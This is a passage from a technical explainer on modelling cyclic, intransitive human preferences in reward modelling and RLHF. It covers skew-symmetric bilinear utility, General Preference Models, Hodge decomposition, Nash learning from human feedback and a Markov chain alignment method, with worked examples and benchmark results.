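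Using such a k requires very few assumptions. If no choice probability is 0 or 1, the log-odds of the choices are always skew-symmetric, so choice frequencies can never contradict this representation. It therefore can't predict, on its own, how people would choose between two options that nobody has compared. But Khan and Uyanık show that in Shafer's model, which also assumes convex preferences, a consumer whose preferences are not transitive must have intransitive indifference too.

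### Fishburn's utility for lotteries

Reinforcement learning also needs to compare chatbots that answer at random. Peter Fishburn's 1982 theory of skew-symmetric bilinear utility extends a pairwise function to lotteries by averaging over independent draws from each:

φ(p, q) = sum over all A and B of p(A) · q(B) · φ(A, B).

Here p(A) is the probability that lottery p gives A, and the judge prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive. Two lotteries tie when the judge strictly prefers neither. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) proves that a preference over lotteries with finitely many outcomes can be represented by such a φ if and only if it meets three conditions.

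- Continuity: for every lottery p, the lotteries strictly better than p form an open set, and so do those strictly worse.
- Convexity: for every p, the strictly better lotteries form a convex set, as do the strictly worse ones, those at least as good and those at most as good.
- Symmetry: suppose q ties with an even mixture of p and s, and λp + (1 − λ)s ties with an even mixture of p and q. Then λs + (1 − λ)p ties with an even mixture of s and q.

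A judge's preferences determine φ except for its unit. For example, if a judge whose preferences form a cycle finds B as good as a coin toss between A and C, then φ(A, B) must equal φ(B, C). Adding von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom turns φ(p, q) into u(p) − u(q), a difference in expected utility, and rules out cycles. The symmetry condition is harder to interpret, and Fishburn was unsure whether it was a testable hypothesis or more of a convention.

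### Building the function from embeddings

A simple bilinear function of this kind is the cross product of two vectors in the plane:

k(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

k(v, w) is positive when the shorter turn from v to w is anticlockwise, so three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87). Then k(A, B), k(B, C) and k(C, A) all equal 0.87, and the logistic function turns each into a 70% chance that the first option beats the second. Shortening the vectors to length 0.895 lowers that chance to two thirds, which matches the frequencies in the cycle of Ann, Bob and Cleo.

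Bradley–Terry is the special case in which each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its reward, so the cross product of two vectors is the difference between their rewards. These vectors all point into the upper half of the plane, so their angles rank the responses. Preferences can form a cycle only if the vectors surround the origin.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, use this idea to build a reward model called the General Preference Model. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a vector with an even number of coordinates. The score for two responses is a weighted sum of cross products, one for each pair of coordinates, and the weights depend on the prompt. With enough coordinates, this can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores for a finite set of responses. The network processes each response only once, however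 many comparisons follow. A model that takes two responses together has to run once for every pair, and its output can depend on which response comes first.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which slightly changes the relation to Bradley–Terry. With two coordinates, the score becomes a multiple of the sine of the angle between the vectors. Unlike reward differences, these scores do not add exactly along a chain of comparisons, though they nearly do when the angles are small.

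Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles built from a dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, against 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. No reward could do much better than 63%, because any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right.

A response that beats every member of a cycle is a problem for two coordinates. All the responses it beats lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so they lie in one half of the plane and cannot form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more coordinates help, but that for any fixed number some cycle leaves no room for such a winner. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward:

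score(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score(A, B).

A response with a large enough reward is then preferred to every response in any cycle. This is still a general preference model, with one extra pair of coordinates, (r, 1), that is not normalized.

The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of reward models, using the best number of coordinates in each case.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
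|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Apart from the first row, the gains over Bradley–Terry are below two points. They are also weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles, because most of RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the right answer out of four, which a reward function could in principle do perfectly. The extra coordinates may improve scores only by making the network easier to train.

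Results for chatbots trained with these models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often an automated judge preferred their chatbots' answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. After three rounds of training, the General Preference Model's win rate was 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than Bradley–Terry's in all four settings. But its chatbots wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length its win rate was 1.4 to 4.5 points lower in all four. Huang and colleagues report a 46.8% win rate on Arena-Hard with their model, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the General Preference Model. They also changed the training method, emphasising the reward at first and the cyclic part later, so not all of that gain is due to the preference model.

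Their cyclic part is not purely cyclic either, because it contains a second, hidden reward. A response's average cyclic score against all the others is its cross product with the average vector. That score would be zero for every response if the vectors averaged to zero, but in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51).

### Splitting a cycle from a ranking

For a finite set of responses, we can exactly separate the part of the preferences that scores can represent from the cyclic part. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat the log-odds of each comparison as a flow between two responses. They find the scores whose differences are closest to these flows in squared error. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences from the flows.

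Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −0.5 for C over A. Reward differences around a triangle must add up to zero, but these log-odds add up to 1.5. The closest fit spreads this 1.5 evenly over the three edges, so the cyclic part is 0.5 on each edge.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Reward part | Cyclic part | Frequency | Frequency from the reward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
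| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 38% | 27% |

The rewards for A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Each is the response's average log-odds against all three responses, counting its log-odds against itself as 0. Bradley–Terry training gives the same rewards here, though the two methods differ in general.

Keeping only the reward part preserves the ranking in this example but gets the strengths of the preferences wrong. Judges prefer A to C less often than they prefer A to B, yet the reward part makes A over C the strongest of the three preferences. The cyclic part accounts for a third of the total squared log-odds. If the log-odds of C over A were 0.5 instead of −0.5, the reward part would also get the majority preference between A and C backwards, because judges would pick C 62% of the time and the reward part would predict 42%.

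With more responses and some missing comparisons, the cyclic part splits further into inconsistencies within triangles of three responses and inconsistencies around longer loops that can't be detected in any triangle. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which people can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cycles are local, so the ranking is reliable for foods that are far apart in it but not for those close together. The size of the cyclic part indicates how far to trust a ranking. However, the method needs an estimated frequency for each pair, and with only one judgment per pair that estimate is 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

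### Choosing a chatbot by its win rate

Without a reward, there is no average reward for reinforcement learning to raise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a game. Two players each choose a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of every response to every prompt. Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random judge prefers that player's response. The aim is the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

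π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

When there are finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. If two players both use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Such a policy is also known as a von Neumann winner, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

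If one response beats every other in more than half of comparisons, the equilibrium always gives that response. If three responses form a cycle, it mixes them. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. The equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two, which is 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. Against A, for instance, B's win rate is 10 points below 50% and C's is 30 points above, but the mixture gives B three times as often as C, so the differences cancel.

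Unlike the Borda count, the equilibrium is not affected by near-copies. In the earlier example with seven annotators, the equilibrium gives A however many versions of C there are, because a majority prefers A to each of the other responses. But like the Copeland rule, the equilibrium does not depend on the size of the majorities when one response beats all the others.

Win rates also don't measure how much better one response is than another. Munos and colleagues point out that maximising reward and maximising win rates can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A chatbot that always gives B has an average reward of 1. A chatbot that gives A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time has an average reward of 3, but it loses to the first in 51% of comparisons. If any policy were allowed, always giving A would maximise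 both reward and win rate.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues train a chatbot against a blend of itself and its initial version. The blend π_mix multiplies a power of each version's probabilities. Each step then raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend:

new π(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y over π_mix)),

where η sets the size of the step. Munos and colleagues also penalise the policy for moving away from the initial chatbot, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence with a weight τ. This makes the equilibrium unique. After T steps, with suitable step sizes, the divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/[τ²(T + 1)]. The proof covers policies that can set each response's probability separately, which a neural network cannot do.

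In a text summarisation experiment, a large language model compared a chatbot's summaries with those of an RLHF baseline. It chose the chatbot's summaries 59.8% of the time when the chatbot had been trained against a blend of itself and a small share of its initial version, 48.9% when it had been trained only against itself, and 14.8% when it had been trained only against its initial version. Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish that either method is better, because the two rely on separately trained preference and reward models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same objective to image generators.

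### A Markov chain instead of a game

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that a game against the worst possible rival is more pessimistic than fine-tuning a chatbot may require. They propose improving a response step by step. From the current response x, the next response y has probability

P(x → y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(U(x, y)),

where μ is the initial chatbot's distribution and U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Repeating this step defines a Markov chain, and the aligned chatbot is the distribution that the step leaves unchanged.

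If U(x, y) = r(y) − r(x), the term for x cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The chain then reaches a distribution proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)) in one step. RLHF with a penalty of weight 1 produces the same distribution. When preferences contain cycles, the chain still converges geometrically, and it converges faster the closer U is to the sum of a function of x and a function of y.

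We can compare the methods on the triangle with log-odds of 1, 1 and −0.5, starting from a chatbot that gives A, B and C equally often. The game here uses log-odds as payoffs, with a penalty of weight 1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the reward part only | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Game with penalty | 52.2% | 26.5% | 21.3% |
| Markov chain | 50.6% | 27.3% | 22.1% |

Both alternatives shift probability from B to C, because C does better against A than its reward predicts. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two methods behave similarly in general. When the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first step of either method approximately reproduces RLHF, with each response's average preference score as its reward. From the second step on, both add the same first-order correction for cycles. Two rounds of training may therefore capture most of the benefit.

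### Optimal policies without a reward

Equilibria can handle cyclic preferences, but a chatbot in a long conversation also has to plan ahead. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies an agent that takes finitely many actions and has preferences over distributions of whole histories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better distribution.

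A complete and transitive preference does not guarantee an optimal policy. In one counterexample, an action counts as good if the history is certain to have a particular opening, and bad otherwise. At the start, no policy can guarantee that opening, so the best plan never takes the action. But once the opening has occurred, the best continuation takes it, so no single policy is best at both points.

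The missing condition is consistency, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportion. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and consistent preference has an optimal policy that never needs to randomise. We can find one by starting at the last decision and working backwards, choosing a best action after each history.

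Consistency is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, and the theorem doesn't require continuity. The theorem therefore covers goals that no expected reward can express, such as lexicographic ones. One example resembles the Safety First axiom, except that among policies that risk the unacceptable event, only the size of the risk matters. If two safe outcomes differ in value, mixing each with the same chance of the event then produces two equally good mixtures, which violates independence.

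But the theorem still requires transitivity. Brandl and Brandt use its counterpart for cyclic preferences, which Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971. If preferences over lotteries are continuous and convex, every closed and convex set of lotteries contains a lottery that is at least as good as all the others. This guarantees a best policy at the start of a conversation, but not that the policy is still best partway through.

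### Cost, random answers and the case for correcting cycles

Finding an equilibrium takes more comparisons than maximising a reward. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that draws N responses from a chatbot and computes the equilibrium among them, using a number of comparisons proportional to N². With 64 responses there are 2,016 pairs, whereas a reward model would need only 64 scores. The General Preference Model avoids most of this extra computation because it needs only 64 runs of the network, and the cross products take little compute.

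Random answers are a more serious objection. Chatbots already vary their wording at random, and Munos and colleagues consider a mixture fairer to people with different tastes. They describe a population of three nearly equal groups in which a tiny change in the groups' sizes changes which answer has the highest reward but barely changes the equilibrium probabilities. The contrast is smaller in practice, because RLHF normally penalises departures from the initial chatbot, so nearly equal rewards produce nearly the initial mixture. If the chatbot can find out who is asking, a reward that depends on the user could also serve different groups better than randomising. It could give Ann, Bob and Cleo their favourite answers every time, whereas an equal mixture gives each of them their favourite a third of the time.

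There is also an old argument that cyclic preferences are mistakes. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that a person who could choose any lottery over A, B and C would choose the equilibrium mixture and have no reason to exchange it. This protects the person only until the lottery is drawn, because a user who receives B still prefers A and might ask the chatbot to try again.

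Whether to respect a cycle therefore depends on its source. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not be errors, since they can come from pooling people or criteria. But if annotators' choices form a cycle because they ignore small differences, as some of Tversky's participants did, they might want to correct those choices once they see them side by side. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the pairwise scores or the size of the cyclic part, and would have to ask the annotators. The standard approach avoids this question by assuming transitive preferences, as Zeng and colleagues still do in their October 2026 tutorial.
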